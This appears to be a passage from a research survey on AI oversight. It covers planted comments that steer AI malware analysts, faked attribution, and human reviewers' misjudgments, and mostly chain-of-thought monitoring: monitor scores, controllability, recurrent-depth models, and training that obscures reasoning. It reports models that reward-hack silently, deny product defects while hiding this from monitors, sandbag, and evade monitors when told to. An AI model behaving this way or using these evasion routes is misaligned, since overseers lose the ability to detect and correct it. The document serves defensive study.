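Fetterman recommends building analysis tools to treat text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction. Current models don't separate the two reliably, so safeguards are also needed outside the model. The model that reads the file should not be able to close the case or release the file from quarantine, and another tool should check its verdict.

When a model refuses to read a file, the system should record the result as "not analyzed". If the only options are "malicious" and "nothing found", the file may end up among the harmless ones. BugsToday advises escalating refusals, which could mean sending the file to a human analyst or to a model that the defender has already tested on real attack code. "Not analyzed" also suits a file that was too long for the model to finish, so the system should record how much of each file the model read.

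A planted comment can help the defender, because ordinary programs have little reason to tell an AI analyst to stop reading. Talos searches for such text. Fetterman argues that such text is always detectable because it has to be in plain text. That is true of blatant instructions, but a search won't pick out a false comment that looks like normal documentation.

Thornton tested deleting all comments before analysis as a defense, but the weaker models found fewer flaws because they had lost useful context. Giving the models the findings of a static analysis tool, which examines code for known kinds of flaw without running it, worked best. Detection reached 96.9%, and the models found 47% of the flaws they had previously missed. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysis could detect every flaw in the set.

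In *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), ESET's head of AI, Juraj Janosik, says he wants AI analysis backed by behavioral analysis, isolated test runs and human experts. He adds that some of these may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex model. ESET sells products of this kind.

### How far style can frame someone else

An attacker can also plant false evidence about who wrote the code. Security companies publish detailed reports on hacking groups, and a model can use such a report to write code that resembles a group's tools. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues tested this at the security company Trend Micro. They gave Claude 4 Opus the company's report on the tools of Earth Alux, an espionage group, and had it write imitations, first in Python and then in C. The code resembled the original only as far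 as the report had described it, and turning it into a working tool still required an expert.

The test shows that imitation is easy, but the researchers didn't measure the resemblance or ask other analysts to attribute the copy, so we don't know whether it would fool an investigator. Because the imitator lacks any details that the report left out, security companies could withhold a few distinctive features and use them to tell copies from originals, much as police hold back details of a crime to test confessions.

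Still, publishing a trait makes it weaker evidence, because other attackers can copy it. Suppose a trait appears in 90% of one group's malware and 1% of other attackers' malware. If an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that the group carried out an attack, finding the trait raises that chance to about 48%. If copying increases the trait's share among other attackers to 6%, finding it raises the chance to only about 13%.

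Comments are among the easiest things to fake. Flores and colleagues note that North Korean groups have put Russian-language text in their programs to mislead investigators, and a model can now write fluent comments in almost any language. The researchers conclude that copied code mainly threatens attribution that relies on matching techniques and known technical traces. They recommend also considering the servers an attacker used, the choice of victims and the attacker's apparent goals. Attackers can fake some of these too, for example by using servers linked to another group, but faking all of them consistently takes much more work than faking a comment.

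### What human reviewers miss

Comments can make people more willing to use code. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an online experiment that offered 173 programmers AI-written solutions with or without comments. Regardless of their expertise, the programmers submitted code that was more similar to the AI's solution when it had comments. The experiment measured adoption, so it doesn't show whether comments make people accept wrong code.

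In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written assertions, half of them wrong, and asked whether each assertion fitted the function. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program if a stated condition does not hold. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

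One function returned the items that two lists have in common. For this function, 92% of programmers accepted the correct assertion, but only 10% spotted that the wrong one would fail if a shared item appeared twice in the first list. Programmers who rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97.

Some assertions came with a comment explaining them, but on average even accurate comments did not help. Incomplete comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, led to lower accuracy than exact ones and raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. Accuracy was 54% with incomplete comments and 63% with none, but that difference may be due to chance. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but that would not make the remaining ones easier to see.

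The complexity of code may affect reviewers' decisions more than knowing that a model wrote it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. Labeling the revision as human or AI work had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

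Reviewers say they are careful with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61% require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. When some uncertainty remains, 44% would block an AI-written change, while 19% would block a human-written one. But these are self-reports, and the programmers who judged the assertions felt sure of their answers even when they were wrong.

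People don't always agree with an AI more often when it explains itself more fully. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), developers read AI reviews of real code changes with different amounts of explanation. They trusted the AI most when the explanations were full, but agreed with it most often (89% of the time) when the explanations were moderate, perhaps because more detail gave them more to question.

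### Which parts of an explanation matter

Readers may not be able to tell which parts of an explanation affected the result, even when every statement in it is true. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores whether a person can follow a model's reasoning separately from whether the reasoning includes the steps needed to reach the answer. Reasoning can be easy to follow and still be confused or irrelevant to the answer.

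Du and colleagues measured the importance of individual steps. They took models' written solutions to math problems, stopped at each step and had the model continue from there 50 times. The share of continuations that reach the original answer estimates how likely that answer is at that point. The importance of a step, which the researchers call its advantage, is

*A* = *P*(same answer after the step) − *P*(same answer before the step).

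In one solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and the two remarks looked about equally important. The first changed nothing. The second led it to find a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%, so *A* was 0.42.

The researchers counted a step as important if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. About 2% of steps in the smallest model's solutions qualified. Four AI models tried to identify these steps from the text, and the best scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

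Training the judges on solutions with measured steps helped, but mostly for solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In those solutions, among the 0.5% of steps that the better-trained judges rated most important, 55% to 60% really were, close to the achievable maximum of about 61%. For solutions with a right answer, the figure was only 8% to 16%, although 72% was achievable. The judges may have done well on wrong answers partly because the model often produced them abruptly in its last step, which made the important step easy to spot.

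All the judges were AI models, so human readers might do better or worse. The solutions were also mathematical, and the detailed results come from a small model. Still, the finding suggests that skimming an agent's reasoning for the decisive moment may be unreliable.

Readers can often test a comment about what a program does by running the program, which is one advantage comments have over such reasoning. A comment about why the author wrote the program that way is much harder to check.

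### Four checks, in order

1. **Run the program in isolation.** A sandbox lets an analyst record which files a program changes and which computers it contacts, whatever its comments say. For example, Unit 42 reports that every FunkSec variant that ran on a customer's computer set off an alert. An uneventful run is weaker evidence, because some malware, like UAC-0099's, looks for signs that someone is analyzing it.

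2. **Compare each stated purpose with the observed behavior.** The analyst lists what the comments and documents say the program does, then looks for an input that would prove each statement wrong. An order of $40 is enough to expose the shop's docstring. In a follow-up study by Kaufman and Murali, programmers who relied on intuition were wrong in 7 of 12 cases, so a concrete test is worth the extra time.

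| Stated in the text | What a check finds |
|---|---|
| Orders of $50 or more ship free | A $40 order also ships free |
| FRUITSHELL only generates prime numbers | It opens a connection for remote control |
| TuxBot protects passwords with Argon2id | The code repeats SHA-256 and imitates Argon2id's format |
| TuxBot is for education and authorized research only | Running the program cannot settle this |

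The third row shows why the analyst should also read the code, since the program's output alone looks right.

3. **Look for a record that the author could not edit.** Useful examples are a victim's server logs, a model provider's account records and the date on which VirusTotal received a file. For an AI agent, the overseer can keep a log on a system that the agent has no access to. Two records count as independent only if the same person or agent could not have changed both. A plan and a progress report from the same folder support each other very little.

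4. **Lower the stated confidence where no such record exists.** For VoidLink, an analyst could write that the project began in late November *according to the developer's own files*. The same wording suits an agent's account of its motives. If the only evidence is a comment and nobody could test it, the analyst should report it as something the author wrote, not as something that happened.

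## Choosing what to monitor: reasoning, actions or finished work

Running a program in a sandbox and looking for outside records takes time, so a company with thousands of AI agents at work can do it only for the most suspicious cases. It relies on monitors to find those cases, and it has to decide what each monitor reads. Researchers usually compare three kinds of access:

- A reasoning-only monitor sees the task and the agent's chain of thought (CoT).
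- An action-only monitor sees the task, the agent's commands and their results, and the finished work, including any comments in the code.
- A full-context monitor sees all of these.

OpenAI monitors its own agents using their full context, including their reasoning. A customer of an AI company may see only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, and then has to rely on the actions and the finished work. The customer misses more when more of the model's thinking appears in its chain of thought.

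### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on hard tasks, models have to do much of their reasoning in their chain of thought. The paper's roughly 40 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The argument rests on the *Transformer*, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only when the model writes a token and then reads it as new input. If one pass through the stack can carry out at most ten reasoning steps that depend on one another, a problem with 35 such steps takes four passes, and the model has to write down an intermediate result after each of the first three.

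Korbak and colleagues conclude that a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough, and that people can normally understand what it writes. The second claim is an observation about current models, which learn from human text and tend to keep using words in their ordinary senses. The architecture would not prevent a model from giving the words private meanings.

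On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. Some have written phrases such as "Let's hack" while cheating on a task. This habit helps monitors, but a model could lose it without losing any ability. The researchers do not know in how many of the known catches the model needed to write out its reasoning, and in how many it did so only out of habit.

Even a model that has to write out its reasoning may leave out what the overseer wants to know. An agent that copies confidential files might need to note server names and file sizes, but it doesn't need to note that the copying is forbidden. Some harmful acts also take little reasoning, such as deleting a database with one short command. The researchers therefore warn against treating a harmless-looking chain of thought as strong evidence of safety. They also call the opportunity to monitor reasoning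 fragile, because new training methods could change what models write, and new architectures could let models do more reasoning between written words.

### How to score a monitor

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behavior from the material it receives. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of it, with a total of 24 environments for the model to work in. They come in three types:

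- In an intervention test, researchers change one thing in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a physics problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can establish independently whether the model did something, such as cheat on an impossible coding task. The monitor has to predict it.

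OpenAI summarizes the results with a score called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as a simple product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and clears 90 of the honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run catches all the cheating but scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags runs at random has an expected score of at most 0.25, which it reaches by flagging half of them.

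Intervention tests need a correction because a model might have given the same answer without the hint. Suppose it gives a certain wrong answer 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. The *total effect* of the hint is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the hint accounts for at least 0.60/0.80 = 75% of the wrong answers that follow it. A monitor should not lose points for failing to attribute the rest to the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) uses a related score, which divides the share of these wrong answers that the monitor flags by this minimum share and caps the result at 1. A monitor that flags 60% of them would get 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

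Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also note, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, that about half of all hints with no real effect will appear by chance to have a positive one in a limited sample. OpenAI had been keeping these cases, and as a result, noise in one of its tests looked like a fall in monitorability late in a training run. It now collects 30 answers with the hint and 30 without, uses 60% of them to decide whether the effect is real, and computes the score from the other 40%. Other developers have started to use the published tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, which the developers chose partly because it exposes its full chain of thought.

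As with style rules for malicious scripts, a monitor with a good score can still raise mostly false alarms if misbehavior is rare. If one run in 1,000 were dishonest, the monitor that scored 0.72 would raise about 100 false alarms for every dishonest run. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms matter less if the system can easily have the model try again.

### What reading the reasoning adds

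OpenAI found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor. A monitor's score also rose faster with extra thinking time if it could read the model's reasoning.

This result matters to anyone who reads only an agent's finished work, because an answer changed by a hint looks like any other unless the model mentions the hint. The same is true of a line of code. But the evaluations score actions and outputs together, so they do not show how much comments or plans in particular helped a monitor.

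OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users. An agent's comments and reports are also addressed to users, so they may well leave out the same things.

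A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor even when it is incomplete. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The written reasoning omits a step, but any monitor that knows the fact can follow it. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability and treats faithfulness as important only to the extent that it affects monitorability.

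Some behavior was hard to detect even from the reasoning. Monitorability was very low in a test of whether a user's suggestion had swayed the model's moral judgments. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, a hint seemed to settle most of the model's verdicts before the model wrote any reasoning, which may explain the low monitorability.

An overseer can also choose a model that is easier to monitor. OpenAI trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can nearly match the ability of a larger one reasoning briefly, while revealing more to a monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and the small loss of ability a *monitorability tax*. It trained each model only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

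### Turning readability off by request

A monitor can rely on written text only if the model can't easily change it when asked. *CoT controllability* is how far a model can shape its written reasoning when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, presents CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure this ability. Each task combines an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word.

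The 13 models in the study were bad at controlling their reasoning as instructed, with scores from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning would probably struggle to keep a secret plan out of it.

The models were far better at following instructions about their final output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed these 61.9% of the time, compared with 2.7% for instructions about its reasoning. Comments, variable names and plans are all outputs, so it seems that in early 2026 a user could stop a model from writing readable code much more easily than from reasoning readably.

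Evidence from actual code supports the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues got uncommented programs from four model families by requiring them to omit comments, and VoidLink's source code closely followed its developer's detailed style rules. Neither case provides a success rate that can be compared with the 61.9%, which comes from instructions about things like letter case and forbidden words.

Removing readability also affects code and reasoning differently. If an agent delivers code without comments, the overseer can still run it or have another model explain it, but nobody can recover reasoning that the model never wrote. But a model may fail a hard problem without its chain of thought, while it can usually write a working program without comments. Omitting comments may still have a small downside, since accurate comments helped the weaker model in the experiment by Pan and colleagues.

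The gap between reasoning and output is also partly habit. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) looked at the first word models write when they reason. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B gives "Okay" a probability of 99.89%. When the instructions call for capital letters or Spanish, its first word usually breaks them.

The researchers then blocked the two most common opening words and let the model choose another. This raised Qwen3-32B's average compliance from 7.8% to 25.4%, and adding an example of compliant reasoning raised it to 49.0%. OLMo-3.1-32B's average rose from 2.9% to 22.5%, and then to 37.4% with the example. A model that always begins with "Okay" could still leave something out later in its reasoning, so the low scores in March were weaker evidence of safety than they appeared.

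The ability to omit information seems partly separate from the ability to add words or change style. Giving models a compliant opening helped much less when the task was to avoid a word. Van Deventer and colleagues compared 12 models and found that those better at adding text or changing its style were often easier to monitor, while those better at omission were sometimes harder. Twelve models are too few for firm conclusions, but an overseer worried about concealment should look at omission scores separately.

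### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Six months after the March study, OpenAI released a model that could control its reasoning much better. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on reasoning of similar length. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time. The rate was 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told Astra to alternate capital and small letters in its reasoning, Astra did so while solving a physics problem. When told to think about anything except a history question, it described a sunlit desk with a mug on it and then answered the question correctly.

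The UK AI Security Institute's own tests also showed a large increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. The 60.9% is close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for its *final output* in March, though the two figures are from different sets of tasks. For Astra, at least, an overseer can no longer assume that reasoning is much harder to change by request than finished work.

OpenAI also ran its monitorability evaluations on Astra without asking the model to hide anything. The results depended on what the monitor could see:

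| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, often only a little and sometimes none. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length.

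The gap did not close in two tests. In one, a patient's opinion in a health question shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning justified them on seemingly independent grounds. In the other, a coding test, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary modular code, while Sol more openly described it as getting around the rule. OpenAI does not consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment. Code comments can mislead in the same way.

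The higher score for actions and outputs is only partly good news for people who read finished work. A score can rise because a model discloses more, but also because it is worse at hiding forbidden behavior. In two tests, Astra's final answers mentioned the hint or opinion more often. In two others, OpenAI attributes the difference to the monitor's mistakes about Sol. In a fifth, Astra did the same forbidden thing as Sol but disguised it less well.

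When OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave covertly, Astra often evaded monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors that also checked its actions caught most sabotage but were poor at detecting deliberate underperformance on tests.

The argument from necessity held up in one direct test. OpenAI gave Astra programming work with a secret side task, solving math problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A full-context monitor looking for unrelated math detected it every time. Real monitors rarely have such a specific target. The test also provides little evidence about agents whose necessary reasoning looks harmless, like the notes on server names and file sizes.

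Fewer tasks now require written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute measured the difficulty, in minutes, at which a model solves competition math problems half the time without a chain of thought. The figure was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 for Astra. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its figure too high. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice, but it found that the model's raw reasoning, though compressed, was generally still understandable.

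OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that the model uses *recurrent depth*. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this technique lets a model do more of its thinking "in its head" before it has to write anything down.

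A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped Transformer, sends its intermediate results through the same layers several times. If a stack of *L* layers runs *T* times, its effective depth is

*L*<sub>eff</sub> = *L* × *T*.

The small open-weight model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, for example, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, for an effective depth of 192. In the earlier example, a stack that could carry out ten steps would manage 20 if it ran twice. The 35-step problem would then take two passes, and the model would have to write down one intermediate result instead of three. Repeating the layers therefore gives the developer a more capable model of the same size but leaves the overseer less reasoning to read.

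Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt mainly feared that developers could keep adding loops, which can improve performance, until models did almost all their reasoning in "neuralese", a nickname for internal reasoning that people can't read. Greenblatt also argued that agents able to reason at length in this way could have forged their transcripts much more convincingly.

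Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but the figure implies that the model still has to write down much of its reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, as did Greenblatt. That paper listed architectures of this kind among the threats to monitorability.

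OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater capability. Pachocki argued that better pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) had made models much smarter without written reasoning, and that they had also become better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's lead author, who now works at OpenAI, said that neither the architecture nor direct training on the chain of thought caused the decline. As evidence, Korbak reported that controllability has risen across several generations of models together with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. This correlation fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't establish that greater capability caused the decline.

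The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that capability explains the whole decline. He would have expected a model as capable as Astra to reach five to nine minutes on the test of math without written reasoning, but it reached 30.9. OpenAI had reported in March that controllability fell as models were trained more with rewards, yet it rose during Astra's training. Mowshowitz also noticed that the losses were largest in tests where the model has something to hide. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI found that length accounted for most of the gap in some of those tests.

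Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's explanation would be worse news if true. Developers can choose to use fewer loops, but they are all trying to build more capable models.

Only OpenAI can test Astra with different numbers of loops, but Wang and colleagues did so with two small Ouro models. They gave each model questions together with the user's guess at the answer, told it to use the guess without revealing this, and had a monitor check whether the reasoning gave it away. Doubling the number of loops made the smaller model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, harder to monitor on three kinds of question:

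| Type of question | Monitorability with 4 loops | With 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |

When an Ouro model worked on one logic puzzle using four loops, its reasoning contained 22 marked references to the guess. There were six references with six loops and none with eight. Neither shorter reasoning nor worse performance explained the overall pattern. On the other five kinds of question, monitorability stayed roughly level or showed no clear trend.

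The researchers also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model that runs its layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When the models were told to conceal the guess, Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 78.8% on monitorability, and the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. A looped model is therefore not always harder to monitor than an ordinary one, although these models also differed in their training data and abilities. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) likewise reports that DiffusionGemma, which also has an unusual architecture, is about as monitorable as the standard Gemma model, even though it writes shorter chains of thought.

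The Ouro results support both the alarm and part of OpenAI's reply. Doubling the loops nearly halved the score on logic questions, so a factor of two can matter. But the effect was limited to some tasks and appeared when the researchers told the model to conceal something. The Ouro models are also tiny compared with Astra, and they normally run with four loops, so running them with eight may have changed their behavior in ways that don't apply to a model trained to use eight. The published evidence does not show how much of Astra's decline comes from recurrence.

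### Comparing the records

An overseer who can see a model's reasoning, actions and outputs should give the monitor all three, because it catches more that way. Testing the monitor on actions and outputs alone is also useful, because it shows how much oversight would remain if a later model wrote down less of its reasoning. Customers should check how much of the reasoning they receive. The UK AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

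*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring a chain of thought can fail: the text omits the relevant information, the text contains it but is hard to understand, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from clear text. Monitoring code and plans can fail in the same ways, but each kind of record also has its own weaknesses.

| Record | What it can reveal | Who can usually see it | How it fails |
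|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Motives, doubts, rejected ideas and the influence of a hint | The model's developer and anyone who runs an open-weight model; customers may get only summaries | The model writes little, leaves out its real reason or changes its wording when told to |
| Actions | What the agent did, and in what order | Whoever runs the agent; a victim sees only what reaches its own servers | The same command can serve different motives, deliberate failure looks like inability, and an agent may falsify a log it can edit |
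| Code | What the program can do and, from comments, its stated purpose | Anyone who obtains the source code | Comments can be false, users can ask for none, and compiling removes them |
| Plans | Intended steps, division of work and stated goals | The user and any agents that share the file; outsiders only through a leak or with permission | The agent may not follow the plan, and the plan may describe people or work that never existed |

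## Keeping outputs readable through training

Models learn to write clear reasoning and tidy comments in training, but further training can weaken both habits, though developers seldom intend this. A reward for short answers or for passing tests does not measure clarity, so a model may write less clearly whenever doing so earns a higher reward. *Optimization pressure* is the influence of a training reward on a model's behavior or writing, whether intended or not.

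Much of this pressure comes from reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a *grader* (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

### Rewards for brevity

Reasoning models are expensive to run because they write so much, so some developers penalize long outputs. The models then learn to drop sentences they can do without, which may include steps that a monitor needs.

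For *Monitorability Is Trainable*, which came out in October 2026, researchers measured this loss in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They trained it on science questions with a length penalty that took the correctness of the answer into account. An AI judge then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for *coverage* (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for *legibility* (whether an unaided person could follow it). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two:

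*M* = √(coverage × legibility)

The geometric mean of ratings of 3 and 4 is √12, or about 3.46, which is close to the ordinary average of 3.5. The two differ more when one rating is very low. Complete reasoning in an unreadable shorthand might be rated 4 and 0. Its ordinary average would be 2, but its geometric mean would be 0, which is appropriate because nobody could use the text.

| Test questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
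|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition math) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The loss was modest, at about 8% on the graduate-level questions, but it also appeared on math and general questions that were never subject to the length penalty.

### Rewards for passing tests

The evidence is more encouraging when the reward depends only on a checkable result, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that this kind of training can make a model easier to monitor even when no one is aiming for that. The researchers link the gain to the model settling on fewer, more predictable patterns of reasoning and paying more attention to the prompt. Very hard training tasks brought almost no gain, and training with longer contexts could reduce the gain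 even while performance improved. In December 2025, OpenAI found that RL at the scale of its leading models had not meaningfully reduced monitorability.

When the grader also judges how the output looks, however, training can affect reasoning that the grader never sees. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize the habit to its reasoning. And because a model writes its output after its reasoning, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces the two together.

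Suppose a grader marks down code it recognizes as written only to pass the tests. In one attempt, the model reasons that the tests use just three inputs and decides to store the three answers. It mentions the shortcut in a code comment, and the attempt scores badly. In another attempt, the model reasons that it needs "a table of common cases", writes the same code with a comment describing it that way, and scores well. Training makes the second line of reasoning more likely, even though the grader read only the code.

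The researchers added a countermeasure for each mechanism. Compared with regular training, these improved the combination of monitorability and task performance.

### Penalties from a monitor

At OpenAI, Baker and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of punishing a model for planning to cheat. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, they found that training against a monitor that reads the chain of thought can teach a model to keep misbehaving while making the misbehavior harder to read.

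Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 if a monitor sees a plan to cheat. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and cheating always passes. An honest attempt earns 0.3 points on average, cheating openly earns 0, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. The penalty removes open cheating, but the model scores highest by cheating silently.

The safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives a small real example from a training run, separate from any production model, in which the grader could see the chain of thought. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Signs of it in the solutions rose by 26% over the run, while the model's use of hacking-related words fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

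In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes the evidence much stronger than the before-and-after figures alone, since a model might also mention hacking less once it had become routine.

### Reasoning that graders read by accident

OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought during RL because of findings like those of Baker and colleagues. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had broken the policy by accident. A new automated system searched past training runs and found that graders had received the reasoning in some runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept the policy.

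OpenAI had shown a draft to outside researchers at Redwood Research, who published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review describes two main pieces of evidence: graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on monitorability, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood concludes that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

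The remaining concern is about rare but important statements. In one of Redwood's hypothetical cases, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader marks down only those attempts. The model learns to stop mentioning the wish, and nothing else changes. The affected grader scored 1.5% of all attempts, so the penalized ones would make up

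0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

of the total, or about one in 67,000. (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) A comparison of average scores would miss so small an effect. Yet Redwood guesses that the training might have covered ten trillion tokens, in which case even this share would come to about 150 million tokens.

OpenAI ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than the training of any released model. Redwood finds the results convincing for the properties that OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but admissions that rarely appear in the reasoning might disappear faster. Redwood thinks it is plausible but unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the grading taught the released models to suppress mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying. Even then, a monitor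 could probably catch a harmful action, because the model would have to reason about the action itself. The greater loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research, graders had access to the chain of thought in 8% of the RL episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That is more than OpenAI's 1.5%, but neither figure measures how strongly the reasoning influenced the scores, which matters at least as much.

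Redwood warns against focusing only on accidental grading, because it thinks spillover from rewards on outputs, or training on earlier models' text, could well have a larger effect.

### Fine-tuning and model-written data

A model can also become harder to monitor through training that involves no reward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* repeats an experiment by Haskins and colleagues (2026) in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B, in the role of a customer support agent, on invented documents. Some taught it to hide product defects. Others described a monitor that reads chains of thought and explained that the model might be shut down if the monitor found it planning to conceal something. None contained an example of disguised reasoning.

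When there was a defect, the original model denied it 0.7% of the time. After fine-tuning on text about the monitor, it did so 55.6% of the time, and a monitor that read the reasoning caught only 39.5% of these denials. The text had apparently been enough to change how the model wrote. This matters for developers because their training data contains a great deal of public text about how they monitor models, though such text was far more concentrated in the experiment.

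Even fine-tuning for a harmless skill may have this effect. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes training gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model in the same family, to adopt requested personas in its reasoning. The model also became better at controls it had not practiced, such as avoiding a certain word. The paper then tests whether the model left out evidence that a monitor needed, both when told to hide it and when not. As the title indicates, greater control can make reasoning less revealing even without training the model to evade a monitor. Fine-tuning can therefore affect what a model discloses as well as the style investigators might recognize it by.

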